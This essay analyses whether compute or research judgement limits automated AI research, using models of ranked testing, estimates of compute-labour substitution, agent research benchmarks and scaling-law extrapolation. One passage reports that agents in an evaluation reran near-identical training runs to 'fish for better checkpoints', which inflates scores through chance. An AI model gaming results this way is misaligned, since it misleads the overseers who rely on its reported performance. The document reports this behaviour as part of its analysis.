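Suppose a company has a list of 1,000 possible changes to an optimiser, and each has a 1% chance of working. Without a ranking, it needs 100 tests on average to find one that works. Now suppose a predictive model can tell the candidates apart well enough to give the top one a 20% chance, and each later one a chance 2% smaller than the one before:

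h(k) = 0.2 × 0.98^(k − 1).

The list still contains 10 good changes on average, but most are now near the top. The company needs between five and six tests to find the first.

| Tests the company can afford | Chance of a success without ranking | Chance with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 66% |
| 10 | 10% | 87% |
| 20 | 18% | 97% |

The ranking's advantage disappears further down the list. If the company keeps testing after its first success, the first 50 tests find 6.4 good changes on average, compared with 0.5 without a ranking. The next 50 find only 2.3. From the 150th candidate on, each test has less than a 1% chance of success, which is lower than for a random pick from the original list.

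Whether tests or ideas are scarce therefore depends on how fast good new candidates arrive. If researchers keep adding candidates as promising as the current best, the company can continue testing ideas with a 20% chance of success. Testing capacity then limits progress, as in Weitzman's model, but with a higher success rate. If few such candidates arrive, the company uses extra chips to test worse and worse ideas.

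Agrawal and colleagues warn that innovators may not benefit from better predictions without significant investment in testing capacity. For example, *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) describes how Moderna used AI to predict the best mRNA sequence for a COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the Chinese authorities posting the virus's genetic sequence. Testing the vaccine in people then took most of 2020.

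### When better judgement means fewer tests

Agrawal and colleagues show in their 2022 model that better prediction can either raise or lower the demand for testing. The effect depends on whether the innovator wants every combination worth having or needs only one, and on whether the tests run in parallel or one at a time.

The optimiser example can show both effects. Suppose a test costs $1 million and the company must choose all its tests in advance. It adds candidates as long as the expected gain from testing the next one is at least $1 million.

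| What the company wants | Value of a success | Tests without ranking | Tests with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change that works | $50 million | 0 | 114 |
| Every change that works | $200 million | 1,000 | 183 |
| One change that works | $50 million | 0 | 11 |
| One change that works | $200 million | 69 | 18 |

If a success is worth $50 million, a random test returns half its cost on average, so the company runs tests only if a ranking identifies some that are worthwhile. At $200 million, the company would test widely even without a ranking, but would use one to decide where to stop.

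AI companies are probably closer to the second case. For a company about to spend $1 billion on a training run, a 1.2× compute multiplier is worth about $170 million. Better judgement should then reduce the number of tests it wants to run. But a company that can't get enough chips for the tests it already wants would use the freed chips to test the next candidates, and its researchers would keep asking for more compute.

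The best order also depends on what each test costs. Agrawal and colleagues draw on a solution that Weitzman published in 1979 for searching a set of closed boxes. Each box gets a reservation price, and the searcher opens the boxes from the highest price down, stopping once the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed. If a box costs c to open and has a chance p of containing a prize V, and otherwise contains nothing, its reservation price is V − c/p. Suppose V is $200 million. A method with a 20% chance of success that needs a $30 million trial has a reservation price of $50 million. A method with a 2% chance that needs a $1 million trial has a reservation price of $150 million, so the company should try it first.

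An innovator can also screen a candidate with small trials between the prediction and the final test. After each trial, the innovator updates their estimate of the candidate's chance of success and can abandon it. If the trials are expensive or unreliable, fewer candidates are worth starting on, and better predictions can be less useful.

In this model, predictions come from data on past successes and failures, so judgement can keep improving as tests accumulate. Weitzman's economy would need a similar improvement in judgement for its growth to accelerate. Learning from tests also makes judgement and testing hard to separate, because a company with more chips gains more of the experience that good judgement comes from.

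### Agents that had the compute but not the method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes close to testing this view directly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to invent a training technique, and Owen and Bye compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or could access the internet. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and a strong baseline to beat, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the results.

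On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both agents used some of their experiment compute on runs that tested nothing new. When they struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance moves scores by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than a typical one.

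Owen and Bye also looked at how the agents did when they already had the idea. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised details of SDPO, partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score of any agent, but fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original result when it was given the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as generating them.

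So the first two agents lacked a good idea, while Fable 5.1 had one and discarded it. More chips would have helped Fable 5.1 only if it had used them to find out why its version didn't work. The evaluation covers only one method, though, and others may be easier to rediscover.

Evidence from more open-ended research is similar. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues blame failures such as misjudging what is good enough to publish, not backtracking effectively and responding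 unimaginatively to flaws in the research design. They also found that the agents kept poor track of their resources, so a bigger budget might not have helped much.

In an earlier test, *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 three attempts at each of five research tasks. The agent beat the existing baselines in only one of the 15 attempts, and its performance levelled off after about 9 of the 24 hours available. That attempt also beat the human researchers' own solution, so the agent could produce an excellent result, but not reliably. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for the agents it tested.

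### What agents find when they have a clear score

Agents have done better on tasks where a computer can score the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a calculation used to train its Gemini models, cutting their total training time by 1%. The gain is small, but the search needed people mainly to define the problem and the scoring method.

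METR (2026) credits AI agents with four records in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that Prime Intellect's agents worked on. METR also warns that reports of such gains are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

Muon had brought the CIFAR-10 training record down to 2.6 seconds, and it had since fallen to 1.98. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to lower it further. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed, but Fable 5 succeeded by applying a technique already known from ImageNet, a larger image dataset. This is recombination in Weitzman's sense, and it required a model that could identify which known technique was worth trying.

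The most informative results come from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger experiment than its May project. The company tested 18 models on the speedrun in 153 runs, each with eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 training steps and knew only that a better one existed. The human record was 2,600 steps. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed in their best runs.

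| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 25% | 2.7 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same number of experiments, so their lead wasn't only due to how many they ran. It wasn't mainly due to better ideas either, because almost every model found the same winning ideas and none invented a fundamentally new method.

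The models differed in how they chose experiments and read the results. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three random starting points, and used eight only when that seemed worthwhile. They also retried ideas that had failed before the recipe changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together.

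Some agents found ways to get more from each test. In 42 runs, they discovered that the same recipe gives slightly different results even from the same random starting point, because the chips' calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. That variation is much smaller than the variation between starting points, so an agent could detect a smaller improvement with the same compute by comparing two recipes from a shared starting point. Others answered a question with a small simulation before using chip time on it.

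These results support the importance of judgement, but testing mattered too. After the first day, Opus 5 closed another 18% of the gap by the end of its run, while Grok 4.5 closed another 6% in almost the same amount of time. The better researcher gained more from further testing, which fits the claim of Agrawal and colleagues that prediction and testing are complements. The exact figures are uncertain because the speedrun is noisy and Prime Intellect extended only the more promising runs.

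Fable 5 closed most of the gap in the speedrun with about 1,700 chip-hours, but achieved nothing useful with 3,000 in InnovationEval. The amount of compute can't explain this difference, but the size of each experiment might, since speedrun runs are very short and an agent can make hundreds of them. An agent can also get most of the way in the speedrun by combining and tuning ingredients similar to those in the published literature, whereas InnovationEval required something comparable to a new method.

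### What researchers think judgement is worth

Davidson cites eight AI researchers who estimated a sixfold speed-up from having only top employees. If a company ran the same number of tests as before, each test would have to yield six times as much on average, for example because the success rate rose from 1% to 6%. But the best employees may also write code faster and run more tests, so better judgement probably accounts for only part of the speed-up.

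The researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, partly because choosing better projects would get more out of limited compute. They were very unsure of these numbers, and they still expected the time experiments take to constrain progress.

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues ran a much larger survey, in which more than 500 AI researchers in the United States answered questions about their experience rather than a hypothetical future. The respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, and academics and people in industry mostly agreed. This counts against the idea that compute limits AI research in general, but few of these researchers can have been working on the largest models, where tests cost the most.

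The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit that prediction, since their agents finished the engineering but failed at the research. If the pattern lasts, automation will first increase the supply of engineering, which is already plentiful, while good judgement stays scarce.

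### Could automation narrow the search?

Automated researchers may also all look in the same places. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine but more valuable when the combination works. If d is the distance, the chance of success is e^(−δd/λ) and the value of a success is d^η, where δ and η are constants and λ is the power of AI in research. The distance that gives the highest expected value is

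d* = ηλ/δ,

so more powerful AI leads firms to attempt more ambitious combinations. The power of AI depends on its productivity m and on the share q of research tasks that it does:

λ = m^ν × q^κ × (1 − q)^(1 − κ),

where ν and κ are between 0 and 1. For a given productivity, λ is highest when q = κ. The table uses κ = 0.7.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Best distance, relative to its peak |
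|---|---|
| 30% | 71% |
| 70% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 23% |
| 100% | 0% |

At full automation, firms would combine only ideas that are already next to each other, and research would stop producing anything new. This follows directly from the assumption that AI loses its power when people do none of the work, which makes the last factor in the formula zero at q = 1, however productive the AI is. Below full automation, more productive AI can compensate. With ν = 0.5, AI that is about five times as productive brings the distance at 99% automation back to its peak.

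In a fuller version of the model that includes competition, AI also helps a firm's rivals. Each innovation then earns profits for a shorter time before another replaces it, so firms have less reason to take risks on distant combinations.

Bazzichi and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that people remain necessary. AI works best in fields with plenty of data, so it may draw research towards well-explored questions. Firms using similar AI systems may also get similar suggestions and duplicate each other's work. Studies of drug discovery offer some support, finding that AI helps most with drugs of medium novelty and in firms that know enough to filter out false leads. The paper also relies on a 2024 study of materials scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which is no longer usable as evidence because MIT, where he was a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

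Prime Intellect's experiment gives better evidence of duplication in machine learning. Its models came from many different developers and couldn't look anything up, yet they mostly arrived at the same ideas. If the ideas of a million automated researchers overlapped this much, they would supply far fewer than a million independent ones. However, the speedrun let the models change little besides the optimiser and its settings, so there may have been only a few good ideas to find.

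## Estimates of how far thinking can replace compute

Davidson and Epoch AI's researchers had no measurement of σ, the elasticity of substitution, from AI research, so they started from estimates for factories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from how much compute and labour four AI companies used between 2014 and 2024. They arrived at two estimates that support opposite conclusions.

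### What σ decides

Whitfill and Wu start from a version of Jones's equation:

g = θ × A^(−β) × F(K, L)^λ.

Here research effort is a CES function F of experiment compute K and cognitive labour L. As before, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra effort helps. Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that each automated researcher takes c units of inference compute to run. With H human researchers and K_inf units of inference compute, the supply of labour is

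L = H + A × K_inf / c.

Better algorithms therefore add researchers even if the company buys no chips. The values of σ and α, the weight of compute, determine whether this makes growth explosive, meaning that A becomes infinite at a finite date.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − α) × λ > β |
| Above 1 | λ > β |

If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiment compute caps F. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since it would let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the condition is the same as when thinking is the only input. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour helps only in proportion to its weight.

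If σ is above 1, Davidson and Houlden's values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, easily meet the condition. If σ = 1 and the weights are equal, they meet it narrowly, with 0.3 against 0.25. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the 0.3 falls to 0.2, which is below 0.25, and growth slows down.

These conditions hold the number of experiments fixed. Davidson argues that better algorithms could let a company run more useful experiments on the same chips. If so, progress can accelerate even when σ is below 1.

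### How prices can reveal σ

Companies don't publish how much research they would lose with fewer chips, but they do respond to prices. Suppose that a company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labour for the research it wants to do. If w is the cost of a researcher and p is the price of a unit of compute, the CES function gives

K/L = (α/(1 − α) × w/p)^σ,

and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

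ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant.

The slope of that line is σ. For example, compute might become ten times cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 0.5, the company buys 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so the ratio of its compute spending to researcher pay falls to about a third of what it was. If σ is 1, it buys ten times as much compute per researcher, and the ratio stays the same. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much, and the ratio rises tenfold.

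Whitfill and Wu collected figures through 2024 for DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. Their regression gives each company its own constant, so it mostly compares each company with itself over time. They also assume AI did none of the research before 2025.

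The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data raises the standard error to 0.66, but the estimate is still well above 1. Taken at face value, it means thinking can readily replace compute, and a shortage of chips would not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

### The same data with near-frontier experiments

Training runs grew enormously over those years, and an experiment that was large in 2016 would be tiny now. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a version in which research needs near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number that a company can run is

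E = x × K_res / K_train,

where K_res is experiment compute and K_train is training compute. (E now counts experiments rather than measuring research effort.) The factor x allows for smaller trials. If a trial has to be as large as the final run, x is 1, and if researchers can extrapolate accurately from trials a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000.

Better algorithms don't raise E because A cancels out, as it did in the earlier count of tests that each use 1% of the largest run's compute. The company can run more near-frontier experiments only by raising experiment compute relative to training compute or getting better at extrapolating.

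Each experiment now costs p × K_train / x, so training compute enters the regression as well:

ln(K_res/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln K_train + constant.

This time the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, so it is indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, thinking can't replace experiments at all, so a company whose researchers and experiments are in balance would gain nothing from a million automated researchers unless it could also run more near-frontier experiments.

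The same history can produce both answers. Suppose a company's wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, its staff grows fourfold, and its experiment compute and training compute both grow 1,000-fold.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
| Amount per researcher | Rises 250-fold | Falls to a quarter |
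| Implied σ | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The company bought vastly more raw compute after compute became cheaper. But each experiment had become far more expensive, and the company cut back only a little on the number it ran, as one would expect if its researchers couldn't do without experiments.

### How much rests on guesses

The weakest figure is the one for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

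Other evidence gives a very different ratio. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiment compute than on final training runs.

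If the true ratio were nine to one in every year, neither estimate of σ would change, because the regression's constant would absorb the difference. But the estimates would change a lot if the ratio changed over time. For example, if the invented company's experiment compute had grown only 100-fold while its training compute still grew 1,000-fold, the two estimates would be 1.4 and 0.8 instead of 2.4 and 0.3. Davidson describes a change in this direction when he says that the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments as training runs grew.

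Fixing experiment compute at a third of training compute also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Subtracting it from both sides leaves a comparison of the number of employees with prices and training compute, so the result contains no independent information about experiments. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but much of that comes from having nearly the same quantity on both sides.

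This also weakens an argument for preferring the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the regression drastically changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. But adding a variable that is almost the same as the one being explained can distort an estimate even when the original model is right.

The wage data are patchy too. DeepMind's accounts cover 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used sources such as job advertisements and salary websites, and assumed that salary always makes up 40% of total pay. If the value of employees' shares grew faster than their salaries, researchers' pay rose more than the data show. If pay had tripled at the invented company, its σ for raw compute would be 1.6 rather than 2.4. The staff numbers include all employees, so they are reliable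 only if researchers have remained a constant share of the total.

The compute figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which misses a lot of research compute. This method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at roughly $30 million, but the company reportedly spent about $1 billion. Again, the gap matters only if it changed over time.

Even with perfect data, 27 observations would make it hard to separate the effect of compute prices from other trends over the same period. As compute got cheaper, companies grew and training runs got larger, partly because researchers had learned that larger models work better and investors were willing to pay for them. The table shows how the estimates vary with the method, with standard errors in brackets.

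| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The version with local wages addresses the possibility that researchers became more productive, which could have raised both their pay and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu use only the part of the change in relative prices predicted by general local wages for skilled labour, which AI companies have less influence over. This hardly changes the results.

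Adjusting the compute price has a much larger effect. The adjustment counts better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, as Davidson's argument about cheaper experiments implies. Because the same purchases are now set against a larger fall in price, the estimate of σ drops to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is below 1, while the others are above it, although the standard error doesn't exclude 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 caps progress at about 300 times today's pace, which would hardly constrain the early stages of an explosion.

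A negative σ is impossible in the model. It would mean companies use more experiments per researcher when experiments become relatively more expensive. Five of the six estimates in the right-hand column are negative. None is clearly different from zero, but the pattern is a reason to suspect the data or the model. With the larger standard error of 0.42, which allows for doubtful data, the main estimate is compatible with any σ from zero to about 0.7. The top of that range is the figure for American factories, which implies a ceiling of 5 or 6 times today's pace.

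These estimates rule out very little, but they show that the disagreement over whether σ is high or low is mainly about whether research needs compute in general or experiments close to the size of the largest models.

### What compute's share of spending implies

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill set σ to 1 rather than estimating it, and asked how much weight compute should have. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's weight. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff but included their shares and a broader range of research spending, and they settled on a weight of two thirds.

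With a labour weight of one third, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). The returns to software research, r = λ/β, must also be multiplied by that weight. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Both measure research effort by the number of published papers.

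Ho and Whitfill also calculated r from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, its compute spending grew by 1.3 a year (3.7×) and its staff by 0.85 (2.3×), while software efficiency grew by about 1.1 (3×). Dividing output growth by weighted input growth gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

| Measure of research effort | r if compute grows too | r if compute is fixed |
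|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so all three estimates imply that it would slow down with fixed compute. Using 59% instead of two thirds gives at most 0.77. The estimates are uncertain, however. The range for language models goes up to 3.21, a third of which is 1.07. OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere, and if that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, the true r is higher than 0.96.

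The division by three holds only if σ is 1. If σ is higher, labour's weight rises as labour becomes abundant, and the penalty eventually disappears. If σ is lower, the penalty grows until extra labour adds nothing. Knowing what companies spend on compute today therefore can't replace an estimate of σ.

### Two models from 2026

Whitfill and Wu also contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It avoids estimating the CES function and looks for the effect of better AI on research at present. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

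r × a × b > 1,

where a is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and b is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It defines capability as the exponential of that score, and under this definition sets b to 6.5. It sets r to 1. The condition then requires a to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

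Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only people's productivity, while total research effort depends on experiments too. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, a fourfold increase in labour raises research effort by 59%, or only 3% per point.

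However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the last four points had accounted for a doubling, which is half of the fourfold gain on a logarithmic scale, the recent figure would be 19%. The paper concludes that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain acceleration now but appears to be strengthening. In this approach, σ affects what happens next because it determines how quickly *a* falls as experiments become scarce.

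Tadepalli separates two ways AI can speed up research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the amount of research it does per unit of inference compute. Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

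Efficiency and capability each have their own measure of returns, which has to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of AI's efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. For capability, the figure is 3.45, based on how quickly AI has become able to do longer tasks and how much research work consists of tasks of each length. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both measures were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion.

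Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experiment compute. Its σ measures how easily one research task replaces another, and he takes a value of 0.61 from an existing model of AI and the economy. He uses Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate only to support the lower end of his range, because the compute in their estimate was used for training and experiments rather than for running AI researchers. In his simulation, σ accounts for 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while the growth of efficiency accounts for 45%. Estimates of that growth range from 1.1× to 3.2× a year. The ranking might be quite different in a model where automated researchers had to wait for experiments.

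His own figures suggest how much the omission could matter. If experiment compute counts as a research input, input growth is 1.15 instead of 0.86 under Ho and Whitfill's weights. The returns to efficiency then fall from 1.07 to 0.8, so the condition fails even without holding experiment compute fixed.

### Giving out compute by lottery

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing data, and proposed experiments instead. A company could assign compute budgets to its researchers at random and compare how much each improved the company's algorithms. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the historical data, in which companies with more chips usually also have more money and better staff.

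The budgets would have to differ a lot. The table shows how fast a team would progress with less compute and the same number of people, according to the CES function with equal weights.

| σ | Pace with half the compute | Pace with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 35% |
| 1 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 4% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |

Halving the compute budget would reveal little unless σ were close to zero. Cutting it to a hundredth would clearly distinguish between values of σ, but few companies would want to restrict their best researchers that much. Much of the progress may also come from a few large discoveries, so a trial would need many teams to keep the result from depending on luck.

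In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed a trial of this kind among the evidence for AI companies to produce. It suggests randomly varying both labour and experiment compute, and using AI instead of human labour to reduce the cost. Experimenters can also start many identical copies of an agent and stop them from sharing discoveries, which would be difficult with colleagues in one company. Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment was fairly close to this design, but it gave every agent the same eight chips.

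The easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help to measure the weights but would be of little use for estimating σ. Doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 38% if σ is 0.7 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish the two.

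A trial with small budgets could also mislead. A team with a hundredth of the compute might find just as many improvements in small models, but some of those improvements might fail in large ones. Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. They noted that a test at the frontier would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

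## Whether small experiments predict large ones

If trials at a thousandth of full size rank methods correctly, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu's factor x represents this saving.

Small trials can save a lot of compute even if they are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate methods are good, and a small trial passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Suppose also that all 1,000 small trials together use as much compute as one full-size test. The trials pass 8 good methods and 99 bad ones, and testing those at full size brings the total to the equivalent of 108 full-size tests, or 13.5 per good method found. Testing every candidate at full size would take 100 full-size tests per good method. But this assumes that the trials miss good methods by chance. If they miss every method that works only at scale, the company may lose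 its most valuable discoveries.

### Ladders of small runs

Researchers therefore rarely rely on a single small trial. They train models of several sizes, called a scaling ladder, and fit a curve to the results, called a scaling law. A common form is

loss = floor + a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how steeply it falls. To check such a law, *ArchSpace* (2026) froze the fitted constants and then trained new models with up to about ten times the largest budget in the ladder.

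Settings such as the learning rate also have to carry over from small models to large ones, because training a frontier model hundreds of times to tune it would take too much compute. Researchers either define the settings so that the best values stay roughly the same at every size, or fit a curve to the best values for smaller models and extend it. Larger models also work well with a wider range of settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

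Choosing between methods takes more precision than planning a run. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. With the slope Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers (b = 0.093), a 1.2× compute multiplier lowers the part of the loss above the floor by only 1.7%. Some of the error would affect both methods equally and cancel out. But *Small-Scale Experiments* also found that laws fitted to separate samples of runs agree near the data and diverge further from it, mostly because small runs give a poor estimate of the floor.

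### When two curves cross

Gundlach and colleagues fitted scaling laws to LSTMs and transformers, with a loss floor of 1.9 for both. The loss above the floor was 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is compute. The transformer was better at every size they compared, and its lead grew with compute.

Now suppose that the first team to try a transformer had implemented it badly, so that this part of its loss was 50% higher at every size. The constant 86.2 becomes 129.3, and the two curves cross where

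39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 129.3 × C^(−0.093),

which gives C = (129.3/39.7)^(1/0.026), or about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The last column of the table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer, relative to what the transformer used.

| Training compute | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Transformer's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 6.10 | 0.04× |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 4.64 | 0.2× |
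| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.68 | 1.3× |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 3.06 | 8× |
| 10²⁴ | 2.88 | 2.66 | 46× |

A team that compared the two at 10¹⁸ operations would conclude that the transformer wastes four-fifths of its compute, and would miss a 46-fold gain at 10²⁴. A ladder could prevent this mistake, because the gap between the losses shrinks from 0.84 at 10¹⁶ to 0.27 at 10¹⁸. But the size of the predicted gain depends heavily on the difference between the slopes. A 25% error in that difference would change the prediction from 46× to either 12× or 175×.

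### Architectures

Gundlach and colleagues tested very small models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for transformers and up to 20.5 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at an easy target loss and 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives about 77×. By contrast, a modern transformer and one without four later improvements had almost the same scaling slope (0.093 and 0.089), so a small test would have predicted the benefit of those improvements at larger scale fairly well.

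Small tests therefore look reliable for most of the changes in this study, but not for the few that produced most of the progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress up to 2023 might amount to only about 20×, compared with 3,360× at 2023 budgets. The larger figure is very uncertain. It ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the difference between the slopes is 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10¹⁶ held at their measured values. A small test would still have chosen the transformer over the LSTM, but it would have greatly underestimated the gain.

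A small test would have been much less help in deciding how to balance model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase model size much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it came from small models, and developers who followed it trained on too little data. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues that assumes Chinchilla scaling is correct, switching to it gives a compute multiplier of only 1.07× at 10¹⁸ operations but about 18× at 10²⁴.

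In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, adding methods to a basic design. The version with sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, had the worst loss of the seven at the smaller size but the third best at the larger, so roughly doubling the model's size changed the ranking.

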